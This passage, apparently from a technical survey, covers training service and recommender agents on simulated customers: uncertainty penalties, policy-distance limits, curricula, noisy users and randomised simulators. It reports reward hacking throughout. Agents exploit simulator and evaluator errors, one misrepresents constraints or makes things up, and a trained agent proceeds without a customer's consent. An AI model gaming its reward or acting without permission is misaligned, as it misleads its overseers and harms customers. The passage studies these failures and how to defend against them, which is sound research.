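Potential-based shaping speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as giving the agent better initial guesses about the value of each action. It therefore can't fix a flawed reward. An agent that earns a point per sale, whatever the discount costs, will still offer the discount. Shaping also doesn't help with a bad simulator, because the policy that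 best exploits the simulator's errors still has the highest return.

### Charging for uncertainty

To make simulator errors unprofitable, the penalty has to be larger where the simulator is less accurate. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the agent on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where r̂ is the predicted reward and u estimates the simulator's error after action a in state s.

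With the right u and λ, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let TV(s, a) again be the share of the probability that the simulator puts on wrong next states. A wrong state can be worth at most 1/(1 − γ) more than the right one, and it arrives one step later, so the mistake inflates the return by at most γ/(1 − γ) × TV(s, a). Yu and colleagues show that the whole gap between simulated and real return is a sum of such mistakes along the path the policy takes in the simulator. If u is at least as large as TV everywhere and λ = γ/(1 − γ), the penalties cover all of them, and

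$$J_r(\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\pi) \quad\text{for every policy } \pi,$$

where J̃ is the penalised return. With γ = 0.95, λ is 19, so an error of 1 percent costs the agent 0.19 per step, nearly a fifth of the largest possible reward. (This assumes a correct reward formula, but the penalty can cover reward errors as well.)

The policy π̂ with the highest penalised return also satisfies

$$J_r(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_r(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

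for every other policy π, with the average taken in the simulator. If π is the old policy, u should be small, because the records come from that policy. The new policy should then be at worst slightly inferior to the old one.

The earlier discount example shows what happens when the penalty is too small or too large. In that example, the simulator overstated profit by $0.60 per customer at a 10 percent discount, and the error grew with the square of the discount. The table includes a penalty that also grows with the square of the discount.

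| Penalty at a 10 percent discount | Discount chosen | Penalised score | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | $12.50 | $8.75 |
| $0.20 | 16.7% | $11.67 | $10.56 |
| $0.80 | 8.3% | $10.83 | $10.97 |
| $3.60 | 2.5% | $10.25 | $10.44 |

The score is a lower bound on real profit only in the last two rows, where the penalty exceeds the error. The $0.20 penalty is a third of what the bound requires, but it still prevents most of the loss. The largest penalty is safe, but it gives up more than half of the $1.00 per customer that the best discount would add.

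In practice nobody knows the true error. MOPO trains several networks that each predict the next state and reward along with a standard deviation, and uses the largest standard deviation as u. Yu and colleagues concede that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they tune λ by hand.

They tested MOPO on records from three simulated robots, with four kinds of records for each. The penalty raised the average score in 11 of the 12 cases, though many of the scores varied a lot between training runs. The exception was Hopper, a one-legged robot, with records that included an expert controller's actions. In that case, copying the recorded actions scored 111.9, training without the penalty scored 56.0, and MOPO scored 23.7. In theory MOPO should have done about as well as the recorded policy, so the error estimate was probably too low, or training failed to find the best penalised policy.

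On all three robots, MOPO also scored lower than methods that learn without a simulator when the records came from a single half-trained controller. Yu and colleagues suspect that these records contained too little variety. This is a concern for customer data, because a company that has run the same policy for years has similar records. However, the penalty still lets the agent go beyond the behavior in its records. With records of a robot running and a new reward for jumping, MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best episode in the records.

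### Models that agree on the wrong answer

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual version of u as disagreement among several models. Models tend to disagree where they have little data, so disagreement is a reasonable measure of sampling error. It is much less useful for detecting errors caused by how the company collected its records.

In the confounded coupon records, coupons seemed to cut purchases by 30.5 percentage points when they actually raised them by 7.5. Five models fitted to random resamples of those 2,000 customers will typically give estimates that differ from one another by about 2 points, though all five are wrong by about 38. More records would only bring the estimates closer together, without correcting the error. A penalty based on disagreement between the models would be almost zero, and the agent would stop sending coupons.

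*DARLR* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, notes that the uncertainty estimate depends heavily on the quality of the simulator's models, and derives a penalty directly from the records instead. That penalty wouldn't help the shop either, because coupons aren't rare in its records.

Disagreement can also be too small when there is no confounding. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined five models of a four-legged robot and found that they disagreed more where their errors were larger, but the disagreement understated the errors. One reason is that the five models share most of their network, so they can differ only in how they use the shared part's output. Another is that each model received the group's average prediction as its next input, so disagreement didn't grow with the error over a long prediction. A larger λ could correct the scale for a given number of steps, but a single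 λ won't suit both short and long predictions. The study didn't include training a policy, so it doesn't show how much an agent would lose.

The same difficulty arises when the models are judges. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) combined several reward models, networks that predict which answers people prefer. This was harder to exploit than a single model, especially if the models had gone through separate initial training, but some exploits still worked because all the models made the same errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the combined verdict of several evaluators as the reward for a language model's answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' score continued to rise.

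### Staying close to the old policy

A company can also penalise the distance between the new policy and the old one, which doesn't require estimating where the simulator is wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to do this when the reward is a proxy. The paper defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under some base policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', under which almost any proxy is hackable.

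For example, a shop might earn $20 per sale, or $5 if the customer has a coupon, and send coupons to a random tenth of its customers.

| Customer | Coupon | Share of records | Chance of a sale | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | no | 45% | 0.60 | $12.00 |
| Regular | yes | 5% | 0.70 | $3.50 |
| Occasional | no | 45% | 0.20 | $4.00 |
| Occasional | yes | 5% | 0.30 | $1.50 |

Sales and profit correlate at 0.82 in these records because regular customers bring in more of both. But an agent rewarded for sales would send everyone a coupon, which raises the average chance of a sale from 0.41 to 0.50 and cuts profit from $7.45 to $2.50.

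For a new policy π and a base policy π₀, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left[\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\right].$$

Here J is the average reward per step, and σ is the reward's standard deviation under the base policy. To compute χ², we take the ratio of each situation-action combination's frequency under π to its frequency under π₀, average these ratios weighted by frequency under π, and subtract 1. If everyone gets a coupon, each combination that occurs is ten times as common as under π₀, so χ² is 10 − 1 = 9. The proxy rises by 0.45 standard deviations and the square root is 1.71, so the bracket is 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26.

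The bracket is zero for the old policy and no higher for any other policy in this example, so an agent trained to maximise it would not switch to coupons for everyone. The limit prevents the loss by stopping the agent from exploiting a bad reward. It doesn't improve the reward, so the shop doesn't discover that stopping coupons altogether would raise profit to $8.00.

The company's measure of distance between the old and new policies matters. Language-model training usually penalises changes in the probability of each action, but small changes can add up. If a shop raises a customer's weekly chance of a coupon from 10 to 20 percent, the share of customers who have received at least one in the past ten weeks rises from 65 to 89 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also limit changes in the situations that arise. They estimate those changes with a network that learns to distinguish the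 new policy's situations from the old one's.

They tested both kinds of limit on flawed rewards from Pan and colleagues' experiments on traffic, pandemic and insulin control. The table gives the true reward; higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
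| Proxy, limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, limit on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Limiting situations as well as actions achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin control, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each uses the limit strength that gave the best true reward, which a company couldn't look up. The theorem also compares two rewards in the same environment. If the simulated customers are wrong, a policy can stay close to the old one in the simulator but end up in quite different situations in the real shop.

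### A live test of the limits at Taobao

Alibaba has tried limits of this kind with real advertisers. In *Enhancing Generative Auto-Bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) train a neural network, called the planner, to plan how an advertiser should spend its budget over a bidding period. Other software turns the plan into bids. An evaluator, trained on 200,000 recorded bidding periods, predicts how much value each plan will win. The planner is trained to raise the evaluator's score, so it could learn to exploit the evaluator's errors.

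One limit, based on the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), requires the planner to keep imitating recorded plans. The team requests plans slightly better than the best in the records, and the second limit, a Lipschitz limit, caps how much a plan can change when the requested quality changes. Together, the two limits bound the difference between the evaluator's score and the plan's real value. Without them, the planner produced plans that overspent, left budget unused or ran backwards.

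The team removed each limit in turn and ran live A/B tests with 6,000 advertisers over 8 days. Over 19 days, it also compared the complete system with MOPO and with DiffBid, which imitates recorded plans and has no evaluator.

| Comparison | Sales value | Advertising cost | Sales per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With KL limit, against without | +1.1% | +1.0% | +0.1% |
| With Lipschitz limit, against without | +1.8% | +0.8% | +1.0% |
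| Complete system, against MOPO | +3.1% | −1.8% | +5.0% |
| Complete system, against DiffBid | +3.0% | +1.1% | +1.9% |

Both limits helped, but almost all of the KL limit's gain came from spending more. That may still be what advertisers want, since they gain nothing from unspent budget. The comparison with MOPO doesn't show that limits work better than uncertainty penalties, because the two systems differ in many other ways. The results also lack margins of error.

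The evaluator didn't have to be very accurate. Given two recorded plans it hadn't trained on, it picked the better one about 75 percent of the time. It was probably less accurate on plans the planner invented, which is why the planner needed limits.

### Checking the database and changing the judge

A service agent's reward can depend on records that persuasive messages alone can't change. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticAI-Supervisor, a training environment from Uber AI Solutions. Like τ-bench, it compares the final database with the correct outcome. It also counts the records before and after each conversation to catch any extra ones the agent created, and checks factual claims in the agent's messages against what its tools returned. The agent loses reward for repeated or failed tool calls, and language models judge qualities such as coherence.

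Comparing messages with tool results should catch an agent that claims a failed booking went through. But a database check can't show whether a real customer would have behaved like the simulated one. If a simulated customer accepts store credit as soon as the agent suggests it, the database will correctly show store credit, and the agent will learn to suggest it to people who want their money back.

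Arora and colleagues claim that their environment mitigates reward hacking. They say that when the reward covered only the outcome, agents misrepresented constraints in about 40 percent of rewarded episodes and made things up in about 3.8 percent. They don't say how many episodes they examined or how they judged them. The checks are sensible, but they report no agent trained with the full reward, in simulation or with customers, so their claim about reward hacking remains untested.

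If the reward needs a judge, the company should use a different judge to evaluate the trained agent. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training on one reward model does not always raise the score from another, even if both learned from the same data, so a second judge can reveal exploitation that the first judge's scores don't show. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, a small reward model supplied the training reward and a larger one stood in for people's true preferences. Training without a limit cut the larger model's score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a limit raised it to 16.94.

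The second judge is useful only while the agent isn't trained on it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that with enough training an agent could exploit the larger model too. A team can also overfit to the second judge without training on it. If the team tries 50 versions of an agent and keeps the one the judge scores highest, it has selected partly for that judge's mistakes, as in the optimizer's curse. The models can also share blind spots, so at least one check should come from outside them, such as how many real customers return their purchases.

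### The price of caution

Penalising uncertainty can make an agent's recommendations repetitive as well as cautious. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) raised λ, the weight on MOPO's uncertainty penalty, using records from a video app. Each recommendation matched the user's interests better, but more of them came from categories that already dominated the records. Users tired of the narrow selection and left sooner, which lowered the total reward. A penalty on unfamiliar actions therefore favours what the company has shown most often, which can hurt customers with unusual tastes the most.

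Keeping an agent close to its old policy at first may not make it safer to loosen that limit once the agent is live, either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, for language models trained to reason, more conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking when training continued online. Nobody has shown the same for agents that serve customers, but the finding is a reason to keep the limit in place when live learning begins.

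The right amount of caution depends on the simulator's errors, which can't be measured from the simulator alone. In the discount example, a shop that tried all four penalties on small groups of real customers would find that $0.80 works best. If it chose by simulated profit, it would use no penalty.

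## Do harder or more varied synthetic customers help?

A company can change the customers its agent practises on instead of changing the reward. Customers played by language models are usually easier to serve than people, so the company can make them more demanding. It can do this from the start or through a curriculum, a schedule that changes the difficulty of training cases as the agent learns. It can also train the agent in many different simulators, in the hope that real customers will resemble those in at least one of them.

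The argument for a curriculum is clearest with GRPO, the training method in the Berkeley experiment. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive score and less likely to repeat what it did in the others.

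Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure 0. If four of eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, it scores about +2.6 and the failures about −0.4 each. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task. When each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a wasted group is

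$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | Wasted groups, 8 attempts | Wasted groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | almost none |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |

A very easy task, with a 95 percent success rate, also wastes 66 percent of groups of eight. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to define medium difficulty as a success rate between 20 and 80 percent, where at least 83.2 percent of groups give a signal.

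Many real training sets contain a lot of tasks outside that range. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) examined Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 mathematics problems that lists how often a small language model solved each one. With groups of eight, 44 percent of the problems would give no signal, and even with groups of 64, 17 percent would give none.

Difficulty also depends on the agent. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes running each model on every mathematics problem 16 times before training and discarding the problems it always or never solved. This left 46 percent of the problems for a model with 7 billion parameters but only 37 percent for one with 32 billion, because the larger model solved more of them every time. Similarly, more tasks become too easy for an agent as it improves during training.

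### Choosing tasks of middling difficulty

An automatic curriculum keeps estimating the agent's success rate and picks tasks where that rate is neither very high nor very low. DreamGym, which the next section discusses, also generates new variations of such tasks.

Other methods change the difficulty of existing tasks. When a problem is too hard, *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the agent the beginning of a correct solution, and a longer beginning usually makes the problem easier. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) can also make an easy problem harder by starting the agent partway through a failed attempt. In one example, this reduced the number of successful attempts from seven of eight to four of eight. A service agent could similarly start a hard conversation after the customer has found her order number, or an easy one just after the agent has opened the wrong booking.

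Most of the evidence on these methods comes from mathematics and logic puzzles, and the gains are modest. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training only on medium-difficulty problems beat training on the full set for all three models, but by less than one point. Training only on the hardest problems lowered scores by between 1 and 11 points. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between an agent's performance and the share of problems it fails on every attempt. This is weak evidence for curricula, since a poor agent fails more problems whether or not those failures impaired its training.

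*When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) compared plain GRPO with two curricula on number puzzles, with four training runs per method. Plain GRPO averaged 26.4 percent correct, a fixed schedule 35.0 percent, and a schedule that adapted to the agent's progress 42.4 percent. But two of the plain runs reached 43.2 and 47.0 percent, about as good as the best runs with the fixed schedule, while the other two got stuck at 7.7 percent. The curricula may have helped mainly by preventing runs from getting stuck. The adaptive schedule beat the fixed one in all four runs, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to claim statistical significance.

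*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage for easy-to-hard training over random order on artificial reasoning tasks. The two results are compatible if a curriculum mostly helps agents that would otherwise succeed too rarely to start learning.

### Learning speed and realism

Let J_s(π, x) be the return that policy π earns from simulated customer x. At each stage of training, a curriculum has the agent maximise

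$$\sum_x w(x)\,J_s(\pi,x)$$

and changes the weights w(x), which say how often each customer appears. It doesn't change how any of them reacts. If simulated customers forget every past coupon, a good curriculum will only help the agent learn sooner to send coupons every week.

A curriculum may even favour tasks where the simulator makes mistakes. Suppose an agent handles a certain refund perfectly, but in 40 percent of conversations the simulated customer gives the wrong order number and the agent earns nothing. The measured success rate is 60 percent, so an automatic curriculum rates the task as ideal and keeps selecting it. The agent can learn nothing from it except perhaps how to cope with the simulator's errors. Such random mistakes are a real risk, given how often τ²-bench's simulated retail customers make errors.

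More difficult synthetic customers can be more realistic, but only if they are difficult in the ways that people are. Instructing GPT-5-mini to be vague and easily frustrated made it less like real participants overall. In the Berkeley experiment, random personas added little once conversations began with real messages.

### Customers who are only half heard

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame (2026) tested one kind of difficulty by having a language model play a cooperative customer and hiding part of what it said. After the customer's opening message, a program replaced each sentence of her replies with the word "inaudible" with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The customer doesn't know that anything is missing. If she wants to return a water bottle, for example, the agent may read that she wants a refund to her original card but miss the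 order number. It then has to ask again or find the number in her account.

This design keeps the customer's goals and knowledge the same, whereas prompting the customer to be vaguer might change them. The researchers had also tried smaller and larger models as customers. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the customer model it had trained with, but this was no longer true after eight passes.

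They trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, with GRPO. The tasks came from the retail part of τ²-bench and from ToolWOZ, where the agent books restaurants, hotels and trains. They trained five versions of each agent: one with only clear customers, two at fixed masking rates of 0.2 and 0.4, one on a mixture of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and one on a curriculum that rose gradually from 0 to 0.4. The table gives the larger model's success rates in percent, where "masked" means a masking rate of 0.4.

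| Trained with | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Clear customers | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| Fixed masking, 0.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Fixed masking, 0.4 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Mixture | 51.0 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Curriculum | 52.9 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 75.4 |

Masking made every agent less successful, and practising with masked customers did little to prevent this. The mixture did best with masked customers on both benchmarks, but beat clear training by only 2 to 3 points. Three runs of a single configuration on ToolWOZ differed by up to 6.1 points, so gains of that size could easily be due to chance.

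The evidence against fixed masking is stronger, at least for the larger model on τ²-bench. Bao and colleagues compared the two agents trained at a fixed masking rate with the one trained on clear customers, at four points during training and with three levels of masking in the test. The agents trained with fixed masking did worse in 22 of the 24 comparisons and scored 7.2 points lower on average across all 24. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because they all come from the same three agents. By the end of training, the two agents were also only 1 to 2 points behind with heavily masked customers, and most of their remaining deficit was with clear ones.

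The mixture and the curriculum lowered the smaller model's score with clear customers on ToolWOZ by 9 to 11 points. On τ²-bench, however, it scored 38.9 percent with masked customers after training at a rate of 0.4, compared with 33.3 percent after clear training. This difference was also within the noise. Each agent faced only 34 test tasks on τ²-bench, usually three times each, so a real benefit of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

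### Why asking more didn't help

An agent that misses part of a reply can ask the customer to repeat it. When the researchers told the ToolWOZ agents that replies might be incomplete, they asked for a repeat five times as often after a masked reply. Success with heavily masked customers rose by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell by 1.2 for the agent trained with clear customers, but neither change was distinguishable from noise.

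The researchers then took 150 moments in ToolWOZ conversations where masking seemed to have removed something the task needed. They continued the conversation from each of these points in several ways. Restoring the missing words raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer to repeat herself once, at that moment, gained 4.5 points, but asking after every masked reply gained only 1.3. Unnecessary questions use up turns, and a ToolWOZ conversation allows the agent only 16.

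The agents were also bad at recognising what they lacked. The 4B agents marked 62 to 65 percent of the missing booking details as missing, but they also wrongly marked 53 to 58 percent of the details the customer had already given. Telling the agent which details were missing gained only 1.5 points, so even with that information it rarely took a useful next step. A later check found that 39 of the 150 moments had no masked booking detail. In the 105 correctly labelled cases, asking once recovered a quarter as much as restoring the words, instead of 41 percent.

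On τ²-bench, when masking hid an order number or address, the agent already asked for it in 76 percent of cases, usually with success. Missing details of this kind explained only about one point of the 12.7-point drop that masking caused in the agent trained with clear customers. That agent had also learned to act without permission. When masking hid the customer's "yes", the untrained agent asked again 74 percent of the time, whereas the trained one went ahead 78 percent of the time. The reward checks only the final database, so nothing in training discouraged this.

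### Giving credit to single turns

GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same score. If an agent asks for a missing date, gets it, and then wastes the rest of the conversation on repeated searches, GRPO discourages the useful question along with the searches. Bao and colleagues tried rewarding agents for recovering lost details, but too few groups received any signal from the bonus. Rewarding accurate notes about what was missing didn't help either, because within a group the accuracy of the notes was unrelated to success.

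Their own method, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO), uses the notes for another purpose. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is still missing, and what its latest tool calls returned. The customer never sees these notes. STAGPO then looks for moments in different attempts where the notes describe the same situation, such as "about to book a restaurant, area and party size known, day unknown". If at least three of the eight attempts reach it, STAGPO compares what happened next. The score for turn t of attempt i becomes

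$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \frac{\gamma^{\,T_i-t}R_i - \bar G}{\sigma},$$

with the second term limited to between −3 and 3. A_i is GRPO's score for the whole attempt, R_i its reward, T_i its last turn and γ = 0.95. Ḡ is the average of γ^(T−t)R over the turns in the same situation.

In an invented example, four of eight attempts succeed, so σ = 0.5 and GRPO scores each success +1 and each failure −1. Three attempts reach the restaurant situation. One asks for the day and succeeds three turns later, another asks and succeeds after six turns, and the third books without a day and fails. Their discounted rewards are 0.86, 0.74 and 0, which average 0.53. STAGPO adds about 0.65 to the first score, adds 0.41 to the second and subtracts 1.06 from the third. The agent learns to ask for the day and to finish quickly once it knows the day.

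On ToolWOZ with masked customers, the smaller model reached 76.8 percent with STAGPO, compared with 72.0 for plain GRPO. But the STAGPO agent, unlike the plain GRPO agent, had first learned to imitate 33 of its own successful conversations. The next table compares the methods after the same preparation, again for masked customers on ToolWOZ.

| Method | 2B, trained with clear | 2B, trained with masked | 4B, trained with clear | 4B, trained with masked |
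|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.1 | 62.5 | 80.6 | 77.2 |
| STAGPO | 72.9 | 76.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 |

Masked training hurt both models under GRPO and helped both under STAGPO, which supports the idea that agents can learn from difficult customers if training credits the right turns. The benefit is tiny for the larger model, though, since GRPO with clear customers came within a point of the best result. Each figure for that model also comes from a single run.

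STAGPO's results also depend on its preparation. Without the 33 conversations, the smaller model scored 67.1 percent, below plain GRPO. On τ²-bench with masked customers, STAGPO scored 40.6, and GRPO scored 39.6 with the same preparation. GRPO scored 24.0 without it, so preparation accounts for 15.6 of the 16.6 points between STAGPO and plain GRPO.

No real customers took part in this work. The word "inaudible" also signals to the agent that something is missing, while real customers who forget to mention that they want two rooms give no such signal. Bao and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

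### Demanding users and noisy ones

Training on difficult customers can harm an agent much more when it starts out weak. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model at Tencent to comfort people in distress. A language model played the user and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the final score determined the reward. In a demanding version, the simulated users said less about their feelings and needs and accepted 33 percent of the agent's approaches, compared with 52 percent in the ordinary version.

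| Agent | Trained with | Score with ordinary users | Score with demanding users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before replying | ordinary users | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Reasons before replying | demanding users | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Replies directly | ordinary users | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Replies directly | demanding users | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Agents trained with demanding users did worse even when tested with demanding users. The researchers suspect that reserved, strict users gave the agents too little feedback to discover what worked. Before training, the model already failed in 76 percent of conversations with ordinary users. The agent that reasoned before replying also got worse at offering practical advice after training with demanding users, probably because most conversations ended before advice was appropriate.

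RLVER compares two fixed levels of difficulty, so starting with ordinary users and moving on to demanding ones might still help. These agents were trained with PPO and a graded reward, so the wasted-group formula doesn't apply directly, though the underlying problem is similar.

A schedule of this kind did better in another experiment. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) made simulated users ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded, and made tools fail or return incomplete or wrong answers. Their method, NoisyAgent, leaves at least half of the attempts at each task free of this noise. It compares clean attempts only with each other, and noisy attempts only with other noisy ones. It increases the noise when the agent's success rate on noisy attempts comes within 5 points of its rate on clean ones.

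The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, using an eight-billion-parameter model on food-delivery tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | Tested with noise | Tested without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Mixed, fixed noise level | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Mixed, rising noise level | 21.50 | 22.25 |

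Mixing clean and noisy attempts accounted for most of the improvement. The rising schedule added only 1.5 points, which may be due to chance. With noise in every attempt, the agent learned very little, as in RLVER. On the noisy version of τ²-bench's retail tasks, NoisyAgent scored 36.4 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for the best of three standard methods. It also scored slightly higher without noise.

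This seems to contradict the Notre Dame result, but the two studies differ in several ways. NoisyAgent made 64 attempts at each task instead of 8, which wastes far fewer groups. Much of its noise came from tools, and an agent can often recover from that by trying again. It also kept every task solvable and left the goal unchanged. Bao and colleagues point out that masking removes information the reward depends on.

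The tests may also have favoured NoisyAgent. Its team overlaps with the one that built the noisy benchmark, and the benchmark's disturbances fall into the same two groups as those in training. A different language model played the users in the test, which makes the result more convincing, but the study included no real users. The study shows that agents can learn to handle a type of noise their designers thought of.

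### Training in many simulators at once

Domain randomisation, the roboticists' method mentioned earlier, trains one policy in many simulators with different settings. The policy can either treat every simulator alike or work out from its first few steps which kind it is in.

An invented example shows why this choice matters. A shop has two simulators and considers them equally likely to be right. Without a coupon, a customer is worth $4 a week in both. With a coupon, she is worth $6 a week in simulator A and $1 in simulator B. A policy that treats all customers alike will never send coupons, because a customer with a coupon is worth only $3.50 a week on average, and it will earn $40 per customer over ten weeks. A policy that can adapt sends one coupon and uses the response to decide whether to send more. In simulator A it continues and earns $60, and in simulator B it stops and earns $1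 + 9 × $4 = $37, for an average of $48.50.

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Sim2Rec*, used an adaptive policy at Didi, the ride-hailing company that recommends a daily programme to each driver. They trained 15 simulators with DEMER, the method the company had used earlier, varying the random starting values and the cities the data came from. The agent then trained across a set of these simulators, with the objective

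$$\max_{\pi,\,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad z_t = \phi(s_t, a_{t-1}, \upsilon_t, z_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z_t).$$

Here ω is a randomly chosen simulator and z is the agent's running guess about how the driver behaves. A network φ updates the guess every day from the driver's state s and the latest recommendation a. The network also receives υ, a summary of the states and recommendations of all drivers in the same city. One driver's week is weak evidence of whether passengers are scarce in her city, so pooling data from thousands of drivers lets the agent identify local conditions sooner.

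The researchers added four safeguards to stop the agent from exploiting the simulators. They penalised the agent where the simulators disagreed, as MOPO does, and limited simulated sequences to five days. They also removed drivers who, according to the simulators, would not complete more orders for a larger bonus. Finally, if the agent chose an action outside the range a driver had experienced in the past 14 days, the simulation ended with the lowest possible reward.

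The researchers first trained agents on 12 simulators and tested them on the other three. Sim2Rec's reward was nearly the same in each, at 0.470, 0.483 and 0.479. An agent trained without allowing for simulator errors scored 0.450, 0.241 and 0.027, so its success would depend heavily on which simulator resembled reality.

Then they tested two policies on real drivers for seven days. One was Sim2Rec, and the other was trained with plain domain randomisation, using the same simulators and learning algorithm but not the network that infers a driver's behaviour. Compared with the company's existing human-designed policy, Sim2Rec improved the daily reward by 6.9 percent and the plain version by 0.1 percent. Training on varied simulators alone therefore brought almost no improvement, and the agent also had to recognise which drivers it was dealing with.

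This is the best evidence in favour of varied synthetic customers, because it comes from real people and the comparison isolates the effect of the inference. But it is only one short test, and Chen and colleagues report no margins of error. They also assume that drivers don't affect one another, though drivers in the same city compete for passengers.

### When reality lies outside the range

Sim2Rec's theory requires at least one simulator in the training range to behave approximately like the real customers, and the agent has to recognise it. Sim2Rec tested this in an artificial recommender system whose true settings were known. One setting, how strongly users respond to clickbait, was 14 in the "real" system. In the hardest of the three main tests, the agent trained only on values from 6 to 10 and from 18 to 21, yet it did nearly as well as an agent trained on the real system. This shows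 that the agent could handle a new value between the two ranges, but not that it could handle one below 6 or above 21.

In the coupon example, suppose real customers match neither simulator. The first coupon brings in $6, but then customers start waiting for coupons, and each later coupon brings in only $2. After the first response, the adaptive agent treats these customers like those in simulator A. If it keeps sending coupons, it earns $6 + 9 × $2 = $24 over ten weeks. The policy that never sends coupons still earns $40, so the ability to adapt can make an agent worse when customers fall outside the training range.

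Many simulators can also share the same mistake. When the Sim2Rec researchers left out the safeguards based on bonuses, the agent appeared to raise completed orders by 8.2 percent in the training simulators while cutting costs by 11.1 percent. In one of the held-out simulators, it gained almost as much, with 8.1 percent more orders at 10.0 percent lower cost. The agent had learned to cut bonuses, which looked like a success even in an unfamiliar simulator because the simulators predicted that some drivers would work more when their bonuses fell. About 15 percent of drivers followed one such implausible pattern in all the simulators the researchers compared. The researchers recognized the error only because they knew how drivers respond to money.

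Fitting more simulators to the same records wouldn't have fixed this. An agent could train on a thousand simulators fitted to the confounded coupon records and never find one in which coupons raise sales. The shop could discover the problem by giving coupons to a small random group and checking whether the measured effect falls within the simulated range. If it doesn't, the shop can add simulators in which coupons work, or in which customers remember them. With a wider range, however, the agent needs more time with real customers to work out which kind it is serving.

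## How much does mixing in real experience help?

A shop that gives coupons to a small random group of real customers can use the results to check its simulators, refit them, or continue training an agent that first learned from synthetic customers. It can also train an agent on real and simulated data together, or compare the two and give less weight to simulated cases that look unrealistic.

Researchers have tried all four approaches, but rarely with real customers. In several experiments, the "real" environment is a website built for research or a second simulator with different settings.

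### What a simulator is worth in real customers

Suppose the shop wants to know the value μ of one offer. A trial on n real customers gives an average x̄ that has no bias and a variance of s²/n, where s is the standard deviation among customers. The simulator can produce so many customers that its average has almost no variance, but that average is μ + b, where b is the simulator's bias. If the shop gives the simulator a weight of w, its estimate is w(μ + b) + (1 − w)x̄, and the expected squared error is

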